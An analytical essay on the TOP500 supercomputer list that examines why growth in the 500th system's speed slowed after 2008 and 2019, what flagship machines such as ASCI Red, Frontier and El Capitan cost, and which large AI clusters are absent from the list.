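The growth rate r also depends on which owners submit results to the list. The Next Platform names China's national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois among those that stay away. In June 2026 a Samsung system in 363rd place ran at 3.82 petaflop/s, according to TOP500. If a hypothetical 137 unlisted machines faster than Samsung's had joined that list, Samsung's would have been 500th and the entry level 44 percent higher. Assuming that no such machines were missing in 2020, growth since then would have been 21 percent a year instead of 13.7, and LineShine's calculated lag would be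 34 years instead of 52.

The choice of 500th place matters even more. The 100th system was 2.1 times as fast as the 500th in June 2008 and 2.4 times as fast in June 2018, so the two grew at almost the same rate over that decade. The 100th has since grown faster and is now eight times as fast as the 500th. The speed needed for 100th place rose from 6.32 petaflop/s in June 2023, according to TOP500, to 22.74 in November 2026, according to ServerNews. That is growth of 44 percent a year, compared with 13 percent for 500th place over the same period.

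LineShine is 97 times as fast as the 100th system. If the 100th system's speed kept growing by 44 percent a year, it would match LineShine's in about 12 and a half years. This estimate is based on only three and a half years of growth, so it is no more reliable than the 50-year estimate. But together, the two estimates suggest that a hundred organisations could have a machine as fast as LineShine decades before the 500th system is that fast.

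## Why growth at the bottom of the list slowed

Growth in the speed of the 500th system slowed around 2008 and again, more sharply, around 2019. The speed doubled about every 13 months before 2008 and about every 19 months from 2008 to 2019. Since then, doubling has taken five years.

| Period | Entry level at the start | Entry level at the end | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 to June 2008 | 0.422 gigaflop/s | 9.0 teraflop/s | 1.94 |
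| June 2008 to June 2015 | 9.0 teraflop/s | 165 teraflop/s | 1.52 |
| June 2015 to June 2019 | 165 teraflop/s | 1.022 petaflop/s | 1.58 |
| June 2019 to June 2023 | 1.022 petaflop/s | 1.87 petaflop/s | 1.16 |
| June 2023 to November 2026 | 1.87 petaflop/s | 2.857 petaflop/s | 1.13 |

These rates use only the first and last list of each period, so the first two differ slightly from the 1.91 and 1.55 that Strohmaier and colleagues got by fitting curves to all the lists. Their 2015 paper is the most careful study of the 2008 slowdown, but it was published four years too early to cover the larger slowdown.

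### Machines stopped growing so fast after 2008

Strohmaier and colleagues split a machine's speed into two factors, the number of processor sockets and the speed per socket. A socket holds one processor chip, which may contain dozens of cores, each able to run its own stream of instructions.

The analysis covers only the systems that were new on each list, because the full list mixes machines of different ages, while the new systems show what people were buying at the time. It excludes systems with accelerators, vector processors or other special processors, because one such chip can do the work of many ordinary ones. A socket therefore means roughly the same thing in all the remaining systems.

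| Growth factor per year | Until 2008 | After 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Sockets per new system | 1.29 | 1.07 |
| Linpack speed per socket | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| The two multiplied | 1.87 | 1.55 |
| Observed growth of the entry level | 1.91 | 1.55 |

Speed per socket grew at the same rate throughout, but growth in the number of sockets in the average new system slowed from 29 percent a year to 7 percent. Over a decade, the number of sockets would grow 13-fold at the earlier rate but only double at the later one. On a logarithmic scale, this slowdown accounts for about 90 percent of the fall in the annual growth factor from 1.91 to 1.55.

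It also explains why the list had outpaced Moore's law, which the paper defines as growth by a factor of 1.59 a year. Chip performance never grew that fast. Buyers kept putting more chips into each machine, and when they mostly stopped, the entry level grew only slightly faster than chip performance.

The exact match at 1.55 is partly luck, because the socket counts are averages over new systems of every rank, while the observed figure covers only the 500th system. But a fall from 29 to 7 percent is too large to be an artifact of averaging. The bigger limitation is that socket counts don't show why buyers stopped enlarging their machines.

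### The end of Dennard scaling

In June 2019, according to The Next Platform, Strohmaier instead blamed the slowdown on the end of Dennard scaling, the rule that a transistor's power use falls in proportion to its area as it shrinks. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Milojicic and colleagues that drew the same conclusion.

The power a transistor uses when it switches is roughly

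power ≈ capacitance × voltage² × clock rate

Suppose a new generation of chips shrinks every length to 0.7 of its old value. Under Dennard scaling, capacitance and voltage also fall to 0.7, and the clock rate can rise to about 1.4 times its old value. Power per transistor is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × clock rate, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half. Each transistor also takes up half the area, so a chip of the same size holds twice as many transistors, each 40 percent faster, and uses no more power.

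By the mid-2000s chip makers could no longer lower the voltage much, because transistors at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. At a fixed voltage, making transistors smaller and faster leaves the power each one uses unchanged, so a chip with twice as many transistors gives off twice as much heat. Chip makers therefore stopped raising clock rates and added cores instead.

Speed per core stagnated in the late 2000s, but extra cores made up for it, and speed per socket kept growing by 45 percent a year, according to the 2015 measurements. This contradicts the simplest version of the Dennard explanation, which is that supercomputers improved more slowly because chips did.

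A limit on chips also doesn't explain the timing well. Machines at the top and bottom of the list use many of the same chips, so such a limit should have slowed growth at both ends at about the same time. But growth in the entry level slowed in 2008, while The Next Platform dates the slowdown in the combined speed of all 500 machines to June 2013. Accelerators, which the largest machines adopted early, may explain some of the delay.

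A version based on electricity is more plausible. Once new chips stopped offering more speed for the same power, a centre that wanted more sockets needed a lot more electricity and cooling. TOP500 says a centre that has reached its limit can build a bigger facility, wait for more efficient hardware, or move some work to the cloud. If that is what happened, the end of Dennard scaling slowed socket growth, and the two explanations are compatible.

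Benhari and colleagues found that the average power consumption of listed systems was almost constant between 2014 and 2018, which is some evidence that many centres had reached a power ceiling. Tight budgets could produce the same pattern, though, so the role of electricity in the measured fall in socket growth is a conjecture.

Electricity is a poor explanation for today's low entry level. KAIROS, a machine at the University of Toulouse, ranked 446th in June 2026 and drew 46 kilowatts, according to TOP500. LineShine draws about 900 times as much. Judging by its core count, KAIROS has only 64 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, so a machine can make the list without being large or hard to power.

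Chips also kept improving after 2019. The combined speed of the list rose from 1.56 exaflop/s in June 2019 to 19.57 in November 2026, or about 40 percent a year, while the entry level rose by 15 percent a year. Benhari and colleagues consider growth since 2013 an exact fit to Moore's law, which they define as a doubling every two years, or 41 percent a year. The same growth falls short of the faster version that Strohmaier and colleagues use. Either way, buyers were getting much faster hardware, and most of it went into machines ranked far above 500th.

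### How turnover sets the entry level

Each new list contains the fastest 500 machines from the old list and the newcomers combined. If 27 newcomers beat the cut-off and no other machine leaves, the 27 slowest drop out and the machine that was 473rd becomes 500th. An old machine near the bottom holds the entry level down until a faster newcomer replaces it.

The November 2026 list had 27 new systems, which should have pushed out the 27 slowest and made June's 473rd system the new 500th. In June KAIROS was 446th with 3.046 petaflop/s, and the 500th system ran at 2.662, as 翁 (2026) reports in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, a Chinese article on the new list. Place 473 is halfway between them, so its speed should have been about 2.85 petaflop/s. The actual entry level in November was 2.857.

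Systems leaving the list also affect growth at the bottom. The system that became 500th in June 2026 had fallen only 25 places, but that list must have had more than 27 newcomers, since 27 is the record low, so at least three machines above it had left.

The entry level depends on how many new machines join the list and hardly at all on how fast they are, as long as they are fast enough to make the list. In June 2026, LineShine and HPC7, a new machine at the Italian energy company Eni, supplied about three-quarters of the increase in the list's total speed but pushed out only two machines. The total rose by 25 percent and the entry level by 3.6 percent.

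Before 2012, about 190 systems were new on each list, according to Strohmaier and colleagues. If that many new systems, all faster than the middle of the June 2026 list, had joined the next one, the entry level would have become the speed of the system in 310th place in June. Otus, a German university machine in 313th place, ran at 4.66 petaflop/s, so the entry level would have risen by about 75 percent instead of 7. It couldn't rise that much on every list, because high turnover would soon replace the slow machines and leave those at the bottom much closer in speed.

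The last column below divides the 500 places by the number of newcomers per year, which gives the average stay if that rate continued.

| List | New systems | Average stay at that rate, years |
|---|---|---|
| Average before 2012 | about 190 | 1.3 |
| 2018 | more than 125 per list | less than 2 |
| November 2019 | about 100 | 2.5 |
| November 2020 | 44 | 5.7 |
| 2022, two lists | 41 and 39 | 6.3 |
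| 2023, two lists | 44 and 48 | 5.4 |
| November 2025 | 45 | 5.6 |
| November 2026 | 27 | 9.3 |

The figures for 2018, 2022 and 2023 come from ServeTheHome's *November 2023 Top500 New Systems Analysis* (2023). The November 2019 figure is an estimate based on The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm*, which notes that the new 500th system had been 400th on the previous list.

Turnover does little to explain the 2008 slowdown. The Next Platform dates the decline in turnover to that year, but the system ranked 500th in November 2010 had still dropped 195 places in six months, which was normal for the fast-growing years. Turnover is a better explanation for the 2019 slowdown. It fell by about two-thirds between 2018 and November 2020, as the entry level's growth also fell sharply.

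### How long systems stay on the list

Benhari and colleagues calculate that systems remain on the list for 1.4 years on average, but later in the same paper they put the mean lifetime at around five years.

The 1.4-year figure is an average over the whole history of the list, so it mostly reflects the years of high turnover, when many machines came and went. It understates how long machines stay on the list now. Five hundred places over 32 years make 16,000 machine-years, and dividing by 1.4 gives about 11,400 machines, consistent with the "more than 10,000" they mention.

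The five-year estimate is based on the list's turnover, not on following machines from entry to exit. About 100 new systems a year, a fifth of the list, had joined since 2020, so replacing the whole list would take five years. That works only if the number of newcomers holds steady, and 100 is a little high even for the years the estimate covers. ServeTheHome's counts of new systems add up to 80 for 2022 and 92 for 2023, which would make the average stay between five and a half and six and a quarter years.

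It is too early to settle this by direct observation, because many machines that joined the list after 2020 are still on it. Counting their stays as complete would make the average stay too short, so Benhari and colleagues shade the period after 2020 on their chart.

They concluded that the average stay was unlikely to keep growing. The November 2026 list is evidence against that, since it had only 27 newcomers, a rate that would mean an average stay of more than nine years. But one list with unusually few newcomers may not indicate a trend, and the count of 45 a year earlier fits their estimate fairly well.

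An earlier TOP500 article, using a chart by Strohmaier, reports that the average time on the list had tripled since 2008 and was about double its historical average. Together, these figures mean that the 2008 average was about a third below the historical average, so the tripling is measured from an unusually low starting point.

### Why fewer new systems arrive

We can count the newcomers on each published list, but the explanations for their decline are mostly guesses. We can at least compare those guesses with the dates of the decline.

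The most common explanation is that owners keep their machines longer. In a 2019 interview published by Berkeley Lab, an expert asked about the effects of the slowdown in Moore's law said that procurement cycles were already getting longer. An owner gains less from replacing a five-year-old machine if the new one is only a few times as fast. Computer architect Hennessy says in his slides that the cost per transistor is improving even more slowly than the chips themselves, because chip factories have become so expensive.

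A supercomputer can keep running after it drops off the list, so longer stays don't necessarily mean longer use, although TOP500 considered it almost certain that they did. Even when the average stay was 1.3 years, owners were keeping their machines for longer than that. Benhari and colleagues give a typical working life of five to seven years. Stays could therefore have tripled because fewer new machines were pushing old ones off the list, without any owner keeping a machine longer. Stays are only now becoming useful evidence about replacement, as they approach the length of a working life.

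Delayed purchases may have lowered turnover for a year or two, but they can't explain a decline that has lasted this long. The Next Platform suggested in November 2019 that universities, companies and smaller countries were waiting to see how the first exascale machines performed before buying. If so, turnover should have recovered after Frontier arrived in 2022, but it remained at 39 to 48 systems on every list counted from 2022 and 2023, and was 45 in November 2025.

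ServeTheHome recalls that the industry blamed the pandemic for the low turnover in 2020. Most of the slowdown in the entry level came earlier, though:

| List | Rise in entry level since the previous list |
|---|---|
| June 2018 | 31% |
| November 2018 | 22% |
| June 2019 | 17% |
| November 2019 | 12% |
| June 2020 | 8% |
| November 2020 | 7% |

The rise in the entry level had already fallen to well under half its June 2018 size by the November 2019 list, which came out before the pandemic began. It recovered to 15 percent in June 2021, based on the entry level of 1.52 petaflop/s in slides from Russian Supercomputing Days (2021), but averaged only about 5 percent per list over the next two years.

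Some of the old turnover was also of doubtful value. The Next Platform complained in 2019 that Chinese internet companies and their suppliers were dividing very large clusters into many parts, running Linpack on each part, and entering each as a separate system. China then had 227 systems on the list. By November 2025 it had 40, according to *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (Balci, 2026). ServeTheHome also noticed fewer of Lenovo's web-hosting clusters among the new entries in 2023.

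This explanation fits the dates, and a change in who submits results can happen much faster than a change in how long computers last. It would also mean that part of the slowdown reflects a change in submissions, with no matching fall in purchases. The counts by country can't show how large that part is, because they combine entries and exits.

### Accelerators spread unevenly

In November 2020, 149 of the 500 systems had accelerators, according to TOP500. By June 2026, 277 did. Meuer and colleagues list accelerators in 18 of the top 20 systems, all but LineShine and Fugaku. Among the other 480, the share is 54 percent.

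The Next Platform calculated that accelerated machines, which made up just over half of the November 2025 list, had 86 percent of its theoretical peak speed. That is an average of about 75 petaflop/s per accelerated machine and about 12 per machine without accelerators. A few very large systems raise the first average far above the speed of a typical accelerated machine.

The 500th system in November 2025 used 2,800 Intel processors to reach 2.57 petaflop/s, while KAIROS, also near the cut-off, beats it with 64 Grace Hopper chips. Buyers who switch to accelerators can jump hundreds of places with a fairly small machine. The machines left at the bottom are disproportionately older ones with ordinary processors.

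Of the 45 new machines on the November 2025 list, 34 had accelerators. However fast a new machine is, it displaces at most one old one, so accelerators have widened the gap between the top and bottom of the list without raising the bottom much. They may even have reduced turnover, if some institutions bought one accelerated machine where they would once have bought several ordinary ones, but nobody has counted such cases.

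The 2015 analysis is hard to repeat now because its method excludes accelerated machines, which make up more than half of the current list. So the 2019 slowdown has no measured breakdown into sockets and speed per socket like the one for the 2008 slowdown.

### Whether AI data centres are taking the hardware

The newest explanation is that hardware which would once have gone into listed supercomputers now goes into AI data centres. Shilov (2026) makes this connection in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, and so do the list's organisers. 翁 reports that the organisers see a shift to "AI factories", meaning large data centres for AI, and from capability systems, which are built to run one enormous calculation, to capacity systems, which run many smaller jobs.

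AI computing power is clearly still growing. 翁 cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the amount added each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year and that the installed total is equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips. Five American cloud companies controlled about 71 percent of the world total at the end of 2025.

How this would reduce turnover is less clear. AI companies might buy so many chips that universities and laboratories have to wait or pay more. Institutions might buy AI clusters instead of conventional supercomputers. Or owners might build machines that qualify for the list but never submit them. ServeTheHome pointed out in 2023 that any installation with ten of Nvidia's eight-GPU H100 servers could have made the list.

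An outright shortage of chips seems the least likely of these explanations, at least near 500th place, because a buyer needs fewer than a hundred accelerators to make the list and millions are installed. Higher prices could still deter a university with a fixed budget, but neither the organisers' remarks nor Epoch AI's totals measure how many purchases AI demand has prevented.

AI cannot be the main cause of the long decline, because turnover had already fallen from about 190 systems per list to 44 by November 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT set off the current boom in AI spending. Turnover barely changed during the first three years of that boom, with 44 and 48 new systems on the two 2023 lists and 45 in November 2025. AI demand may have prevented a recovery. It is also a reasonable explanation for the drop from 45 to 27 in the past year, though only one list so far shows that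 drop.

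## What number-one machines cost, and what the same performance costs later

The TOP500 records a machine's speed but not its price. A new number one may be much faster than number 500 because chips have improved or because its owner spent more, and prices help to distinguish the two. Prices also show how quickly top performance becomes affordable. In June 2008 only Los Alamos had a machine on the list that reached a petaflop/s, and today that speed costs roughly $1 million.

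### What ten flagships cost

The prices below come from contracts, budget papers, laboratory statements and press reports. The 2025 figures include US consumer price inflation since the year in brackets. ASCI Purple, Trinity, Sierra and Aurora never ranked first, but they help fill the gaps between machines that did.

| Machine | Price at the time, $ million | Price in 2025 dollars, $ million | What it covers | Rmax, petaflop/s | 2025 $ million per petaflop/s |
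|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red | 55 (1995) | 116 | development and machine | 0.00107 | 109,000 |
| ASCI White | 110 (2000) | 206 | machine | 0.00494 | 41,600 |
| Earth Simulator | about 500 (2002) | 895 | machine, processor development, building | 0.0359 | 25,000 |
| BlueGene/L and ASCI Purple | 290 (2002) | 519 | both machines | 0.281 (BlueGene/L only) | under 1,850 |
| Trinity | 187 (2016) | 251 | system, without site preparation | under 41.8 | over 6.0 |
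| Sierra | 171 (2018) | 219 | system, without site preparation | under 125.7 | over 1.7 |
| Frontier | over 600 (2019) | 756 | development and machine | 1,102 | 0.69 |
| Aurora | about 600 (2019) | 756 | no breakdown | 1,012 | 0.75 |
| El Capitan | 600 (2019) | 756 | development and machine, without site preparation | 1,742 | 0.43 |

Three rows give only upper or lower limits on the cost per petaflop/s. Tech Monitor gives one combined price for BlueGene/L and ASCI Purple, so dividing it by BlueGene/L's speed in November 2005 overstates the cost. For Trinity and Sierra, GAO's *High-Performance Computing* (2021), an audit by the US Congress's spending watchdog, gives only the theoretical peak speed, so the true cost per petaflop/s was higher than shown.

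The prices also cover different things. *Reinventing High Performance Computing* (Reed, Gannon and Dongarra, 2022) puts the Earth Simulator at about $500 million, including a special building, and a large part of the money helped NEC develop its processors. ASCI Red's price also includes design work, because Intel had nothing like it for sale. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia Putting Expertise in Advanced Software Applications into Teraflops Supercomputer* calls the $55 million a development contract. Route Fifty's *DOE picks Intel to Build teraflops machine* (1995) gives $46 million for the same agreement. The lower figure would cut ASCI Red's cost per petaflop/s by a sixth, a small change next to the 250,000-fold fall between ASCI Red and El Capitan.

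None of these prices includes the staff and software needed to make use of the machines. ASCI Red was part of a programme to simulate nuclear weapons. Only about 15 percent of the programme's money went to computers in its first decade, according to its official history, *Delivering Insight*. Reed and colleagues put the software and research project for the three American exascale machines at $1.8 billion over seven years, as much as the machines cost.

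Running costs are also large. Over four years in the 1990s, the US Department of Energy spent $301.5 million on new supercomputers and $526 million on running them, according to Nextgov's *GAO* (1998). The Department of Energy's *Advanced Scientific Computing Research FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $265 million for Oak Ridge's computing facility in a single year. That covers running costs such as staff, power and maintenance, but also work on Frontier's successor.

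### Frontier and El Capitan as purchases

The Department of Energy ordered Frontier and El Capitan from Cray within three months of each other and for about the same price. El Capitan debuted two and a half years after Frontier and was 58 percent faster than Frontier had been at its debut.

| | Frontier | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|
| Contract announced | May 2019 | August 2019 |
| Total value | over $600 million | $600 million |
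| Development | about $100 million | up to $105 million |
| Building the machine | about $500 million | up to $523 million |
| First list | June 2022 | November 2024 |
| Rmax at debut | 1.102 exaflop/s | 1.742 exaflop/s |
| Accelerators at debut | 37,632 | 44,544 |
| Linpack speed per accelerator | 29 teraflop/s | 39 teraflop/s |
| Power draw on Linpack | 21.1 megawatts | 30 megawatts |
| Total value per accelerator | $15,900 | $13,500 |

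For Frontier, the Department of Energy (2019) announced only a combined total for "the system and technology development". The split between the two comes from AnandTech and ServeTheHome. ServeTheHome describes the development contract as work on the programming environment. The number of accelerators comes from HPCwire (2022).

GAO provides a more detailed account of El Capitan's costs. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, bought the machine. The development and construction contracts had a combined ceiling of $628 million, but NNSA expected to spend about $559 million. It also expected to pay only half the development cost, with the department's Office of Science paying the rest through Oak Ridge.

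The contracts divided the work into 105 milestones. By August 2020 NNSA had paid $11.3 million for the first ten, and it could still cancel the machine at a review planned for early 2022. It had also put off part of the design until better technology was available. In July 2020 it changed the contract to get a much faster machine, and its officials said the change added no cost.

That decision made El Capitan much better value. The original requirement was a peak of more than 1.5 exaflop/s, which GAO translated into less than $400 per teraflop/s. El Capitan's peak is now 2.82 exaflop/s, or about $213 per teraflop/s at the announced price. But NNSA waited longer for its machine, which the department had expected in late 2022.

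According to Lockwood's *El Capitan*, the machine has 44,544 accelerators and draws 30 megawatts on Linpack. Electricity at Oak Ridge costs roughly a dollar per watt per year, according to The Next Platform. At that rate, electricity would cost about $21 million a year for Frontier's debut configuration and about $30 million a year for El Capitan, or $150 million over five years. In a separate building project, Livermore raised its computing centre's electrical capacity from 45 to 85 megawatts and more than doubled its cooling (NNSA, 2022).

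Frontier and El Capitan have both grown since their debuts. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Frontier User Guide* now lists 9,856 nodes with four accelerators each, 5 percent more than HPCwire's figure. Frontier's Linpack score has risen 23 percent. Its power draw on the benchmark has risen 17 percent, according to TOP500's *Frontier*. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory lists 46,080 accelerators for El Capitan and a peak draw of 36 megawatts.

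NNSA paid for El Capitan to get simulation results sooner. It estimated that a full, detailed simulation of a weapon took 259 days on Sierra and would take 16 to 32 on El Capitan. Before El Capitan, weapon designers sometimes had to run cruder simulations to get an answer in time.

### Have flagships kept getting dearer?

American flagship supercomputers have become much more expensive since the 1990s, but the increase came in steps. El Capitan cost 6.5 times as much as ASCI Red after inflation. ASCI Red's price was normal for its time. According to GAO, the Department of Energy planned in the late 1990s to buy five major supercomputers for $257 million, an average of about $100 million each in today's money.

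The prices of the weapons laboratories' machines then rose little for a long time. Sierra, in 2018, cost only slightly more after inflation than ASCI White had in 2000, and less than Trinity, the flagship NNSA had bought for Los Alamos two years earlier. But El Capitan cost $600 million, more than Trinity, Sierra and Crossroads (another Los Alamos machine) combined.

Prices didn't rise steadily in Japan either. The Earth Simulator cost about $895 million in 2025 dollars, more than El Capitan, though the building accounts for part of the difference. The K computer was also very expensive. Both machines used processors designed in Japan for scientific computing, and paying for a new processor as well as a computer is expensive in any decade.

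Reed and colleagues point out that the United States spent more than Japan at the time of the Earth Simulator, but spread the money over several machines. Some of the later rise in flagship prices may therefore reflect a decision to buy fewer, larger computers.

### How much of the speed came from money

A machine's speed is its price multiplied by the speed each dollar buys. Growth between two flagships therefore splits into two factors:

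growth in speed = growth in price × growth in speed per dollar

From ASCI Red to El Capitan, using debut speeds and 2025 dollars:

growth in speed = 1,742,000 ÷ 1.068 ≈ 1,630,000
growth in price = 756 ÷ 116 ≈ 6.5
growth in speed per dollar ≈ 1,630,000 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 250,000

Spending rose 6.5-fold, while performance rose 1,630,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for 13 percent of the growth in performance (ln(6.5) ÷ ln(1,630,000) = 0.13), and better price-performance accounts for 87 percent. If the United States had kept spending $116 million, its fastest machine in 2024 would have reached about 270 petaflop/s instead of 1,742.

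The same calculation gives very different results for shorter periods:

| Pair | Years between debuts | Growth in speed | Growth in price | Yearly growth in speed per dollar | Share due to higher spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red to ASCI White | 3.5 | 4.6 times | 1.8 times | 32% | 37% |
| ASCI White to Frontier | 21.5 | 223,000 times | 3.7 times | 67% | 11% |
| Sierra to El Capitan | 6.5 | 22 times | 3.5 times | 33% | 40% |
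| Frontier to El Capitan | 2.5 | 1.6 times | none | 20% | none |

The Sierra row compares peak speeds because those are the only speeds GAO gives. This is probably the fairest comparison, since Sierra and El Capitan were installed at the same laboratory and did the same kind of work. El Capitan's much higher budget accounts for two-fifths of its advantage over Sierra.

Price-performance improved much faster in the early 2000s than the recent rates of 20 and 33 percent a year. Even if BlueGene/L accounted for the entire combined price of itself and ASCI Purple, it gave at least 22 times as much speed per dollar in 2005 as ASCI White did in 2000. That is a gain of more than 85 percent a year, close to the entry level's growth rate at the time.

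Those two recent figures are uncertain because both depend on El Capitan and on prices agreed five years before it appeared. Frontier's debut score was also well below what it later achieved. El Capitan's current score is only 1.34 times Frontier's, or about 12 percent growth a year over the same 2.5 years.

Morgan (2026), in *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing*, argues that supercomputing has fallen behind Moore's law mainly because of budgets and much less because of technology. Prices partly support this. If speed per dollar improves by 20 to 33 percent a year, total spending would have to rise by only 6 to 18 percent a year for performance to double every two years. But returning to the list's old growth rate of 91 percent a year would require budgets to rise by 44 to 59 percent a year. No government could sustain that for long, so a return to the old rate depends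 on technology.

### The machines now on order

In October 2025, AMD (2025) and the Department of Energy announced two more machines for Oak Ridge, Lux and Discovery, as a combined investment of $1 billion. The money is partly private, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the government will share the machines' capacity with the companies involved, which include AMD, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Oracle. The $1 billion should therefore not be read as the price of a single flagship machine.

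Lux is already running and entered the November 2026 list in 14th place, according to *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026). AMD describes it as a machine for training, adapting and running AI models, so its Linpack score is a poor guide to what the money bought.

Discovery, Frontier's successor, is the better comparison. heise online's *Supercomputers* puts its cost at around $500 million, which would make it about a third cheaper than Frontier after adjusting for inflation. Oak Ridge expects to receive it in 2028 and open it to users in 2029.

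The original request to manufacturers was for three to five times Frontier's throughput, or up to about 8.5 exaflop/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *US requests proposals for next-gen Discovery supercomputer*. If that refers to peak speed, Discovery would offer 2.7 to 4.6 times the speed per dollar of El Capitan, an improvement of 28 to 46 percent a year. But laboratories often set such targets for real applications, and AMD's announcement emphasizes memory and network bandwidth and does not promise a Linpack score. Discovery could therefore meet its target and still score lower on the TOP500 than these figures imply.

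### The Linpack speed of one H100

Knowing how much performance a single modern chip can supply helps in estimating what a former number-one machine's performance would cost today. Microsoft's Eagle, seventh on the June 2026 list, is a good system for measuring this because it is a very large cluster of Nvidia H100s, a chip that many AI companies have used. TOP500 lists Eagle's speed as 561.2 petaflop/s but doesn't list the number of chips.

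The number follows from Eagle's core count of 2,073,600. TOP500 counts each of an H100's 132 processing blocks as a core. Each of Eagle's servers has eight H100s and two 48-core Intel processors:

cores per server = 8 × 132 + 2 × 48 = 1,152
servers = 2,073,600 ÷ 1,152 = 1,800
H100s = 1,800 × 8 = 14,400
speed per H100 = 561.2 petaflop/s ÷ 14,400 ≈ 39 teraflop/s

One H100 in Eagle is about 36 times as fast as ASCI Red was at its debut, when it filled 85 cabinets at Sandia. The H100 is also as fast as one accelerator in El Capitan.

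Smaller clusters get more performance from the same chip. Samsung's system near the bottom of the list has 11,200 cores, which by the same method works out to ten servers with 80 H100s in total. It runs at 3.82 petaflop/s, or 48 teraflop/s per chip. A large cluster usually loses some speed per chip because more chips have to exchange data, and its owner may spend less time tuning it for Linpack.

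### What Roadrunner's petaflop/s costs today

Matching Roadrunner's 1.026 petaflop/s would take 22 H100s at Samsung's speed per chip or 27 at Eagle's. These chips usually come in servers of eight, so a buyer would need three or four servers.

H100 prices vary with the buyer and the year, so the table uses three assumed prices. It adds an assumed 50 percent for the rest of the servers and the network.

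| Assumed price per H100 | Three servers, $ million | Four servers, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| $30,000 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| $40,000 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Government purchases suggest these figures are about right for a small buyer and high for a large one. The Department of Energy's *NNSA taps Dell Technologies to provide expanded computing resources* describes a contract worth at least $40 million for more than 40 petaflop/s of ordinary clusters, with deliveries from 2022 to 2025. That is about $1 million per petaflop/s, probably measured at peak speed. At El Capitan's price per petaflop/s, Roadrunner's speed would cost about $450,000 in 2025 dollars, including a share of the development money.

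At the Earth Simulator's 2002 price per flop/s, a petaflop/s would have cost $25 billion in today's money. Even at $1.4 million per petaflop/s, the price has since fallen about 18,000-fold.

A given speed also takes much less electricity than it used to. *Frontier Exascale Architecture AMD MI250x and HPE Slingshot* (Holmen, 2024) reports that Jaguar used 7 megawatts for a peak of 2.3 petaflop/s, while Frontier uses 29 megawatts for about 2,000 petaflop/s, a roughly 200-fold drop in power per petaflop/s. At a dollar per watt per year, Jaguar would cost $7 million a year to power, about three times what it would cost to replace it at NNSA's price for ordinary clusters. These power costs help explain why owners retire former number-one machines so early.

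The price of a place on the list has changed much less. At the Earth Simulator's cost per petaflop/s, the 500th system of June 2002 would have cost about $3.4 million in 2025 dollars. Today's entry level of 2.857 petaflop/s would cost $1.2 million at El Capitan's cost per petaflop/s, or about $3.3 million with H100s at $30,000 each. These figures are rough because small machines don't cost the same per petaflop/s as flagships, but they give no sign that the bottom of the list has become more expensive.

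Matching the K computer's debut speed of 8.16 petaflop/s would now cost between $3.5 million and $9.4 million, which many universities and companies could afford. Yet the 500th fastest system is still slower than that, so high prices can't be the main reason the list is taking so long to catch up.

A falling price therefore gives a shorter estimate of exclusivity than the ranking does. Suppose speed per dollar keeps improving by 20 to 33 percent a year, and take $10 million as a price that many organisations could pay. El Capitan's debut performance cost $756 million in 2025 dollars, so its price has to fall by a factor of 76:

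at 33 percent a year: ln(76) ÷ ln(1.33) ≈ 15 years
at 20 percent a year: ln(76) ÷ ln(1.20) ≈ 24 years

Counting from El Capitan's debut, its performance would cost $10 million sometime between 2039 and 2049. If the 500th system's performance kept growing at its recent rate, it would not match El Capitan's until about 2076.

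## Large computers that are missing from the list

The TOP500 ranks only computers whose owners submit a score. Many computers faster than the 500th system are missing because their owners never submit one, so the 500th system on the list is not the 500th most powerful computer in the world.

The entry level is easier to picture in chips. One H100 reaches about 39 teraflop/s on HPL, judging by Microsoft's Eagle, so the November 2026 entry level takes:

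2,857 teraflop/s ÷ 39 teraflop/s per chip ≈ 73 chips

Ten servers with eight chips each are enough to make the list, and a small, well-tuned cluster needs even fewer. Arka AI/ML, a weather research cluster in Pune, India, ranked 494th on the June 2026 list by Meuer and colleagues. Its core count implies seven servers with 56 H100s in total, so its 2.703 petaflop/s comes to about 48 teraflop/s per chip. With an eighth server, it would have cleared the November entry level too.

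### Who does not submit

*Green HPC* (Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues, 2024) observes that the list was fairly complete in its early years but has become less so over the past decade. In particular, it notes that the list lacks most of the big systems owned by hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. It attributes such gaps mainly to "geopolitical or economical reasons" and adds that some large companies have no interest in taking part.

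In *TOP500 at ISC'26*, Cozma (2026) asks why the list leaves out machines like Colossus 2, xAI's cluster of more than 550,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. If each chip ran HPL at 33 teraflop/s, the speed SoftBank gets from its Blackwell chips, Colossus 2 would reach about 18 exaflop/s, close to the 19.57 exaflop/s of all 500 listed systems combined. Its real score would probably be lower, because very large clusters lose speed per chip and some versions of Blackwell are much slower at 64-bit arithmetic, but even a quarter of 18 exaflop/s would put it far ahead of LineShine.

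AI companies probably have reasons other than cost for not running the test. LineShine's run took about four and a half hours. Occupying 100,000 chips for that long would cost $900,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, plus the engineers' time for tuning. That is very little compared with the price of the chips. But an AI company gains very little from a good score at solving equations in 64-bit arithmetic, and publishing the result gives away information. For example, Eagle's core count is enough to work out that it has 14,400 H100s.

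Smaller cloud companies have more reason to advertise. Nebius, a Dutch AI cloud company, is 15th on the June list with a cluster of Nvidia H200s, and Core42 is 18th with one in Buffalo, New York. Microsoft submits only some of its computers, including Eagle, in seventh place, and a research cluster from 2019, in 498th.

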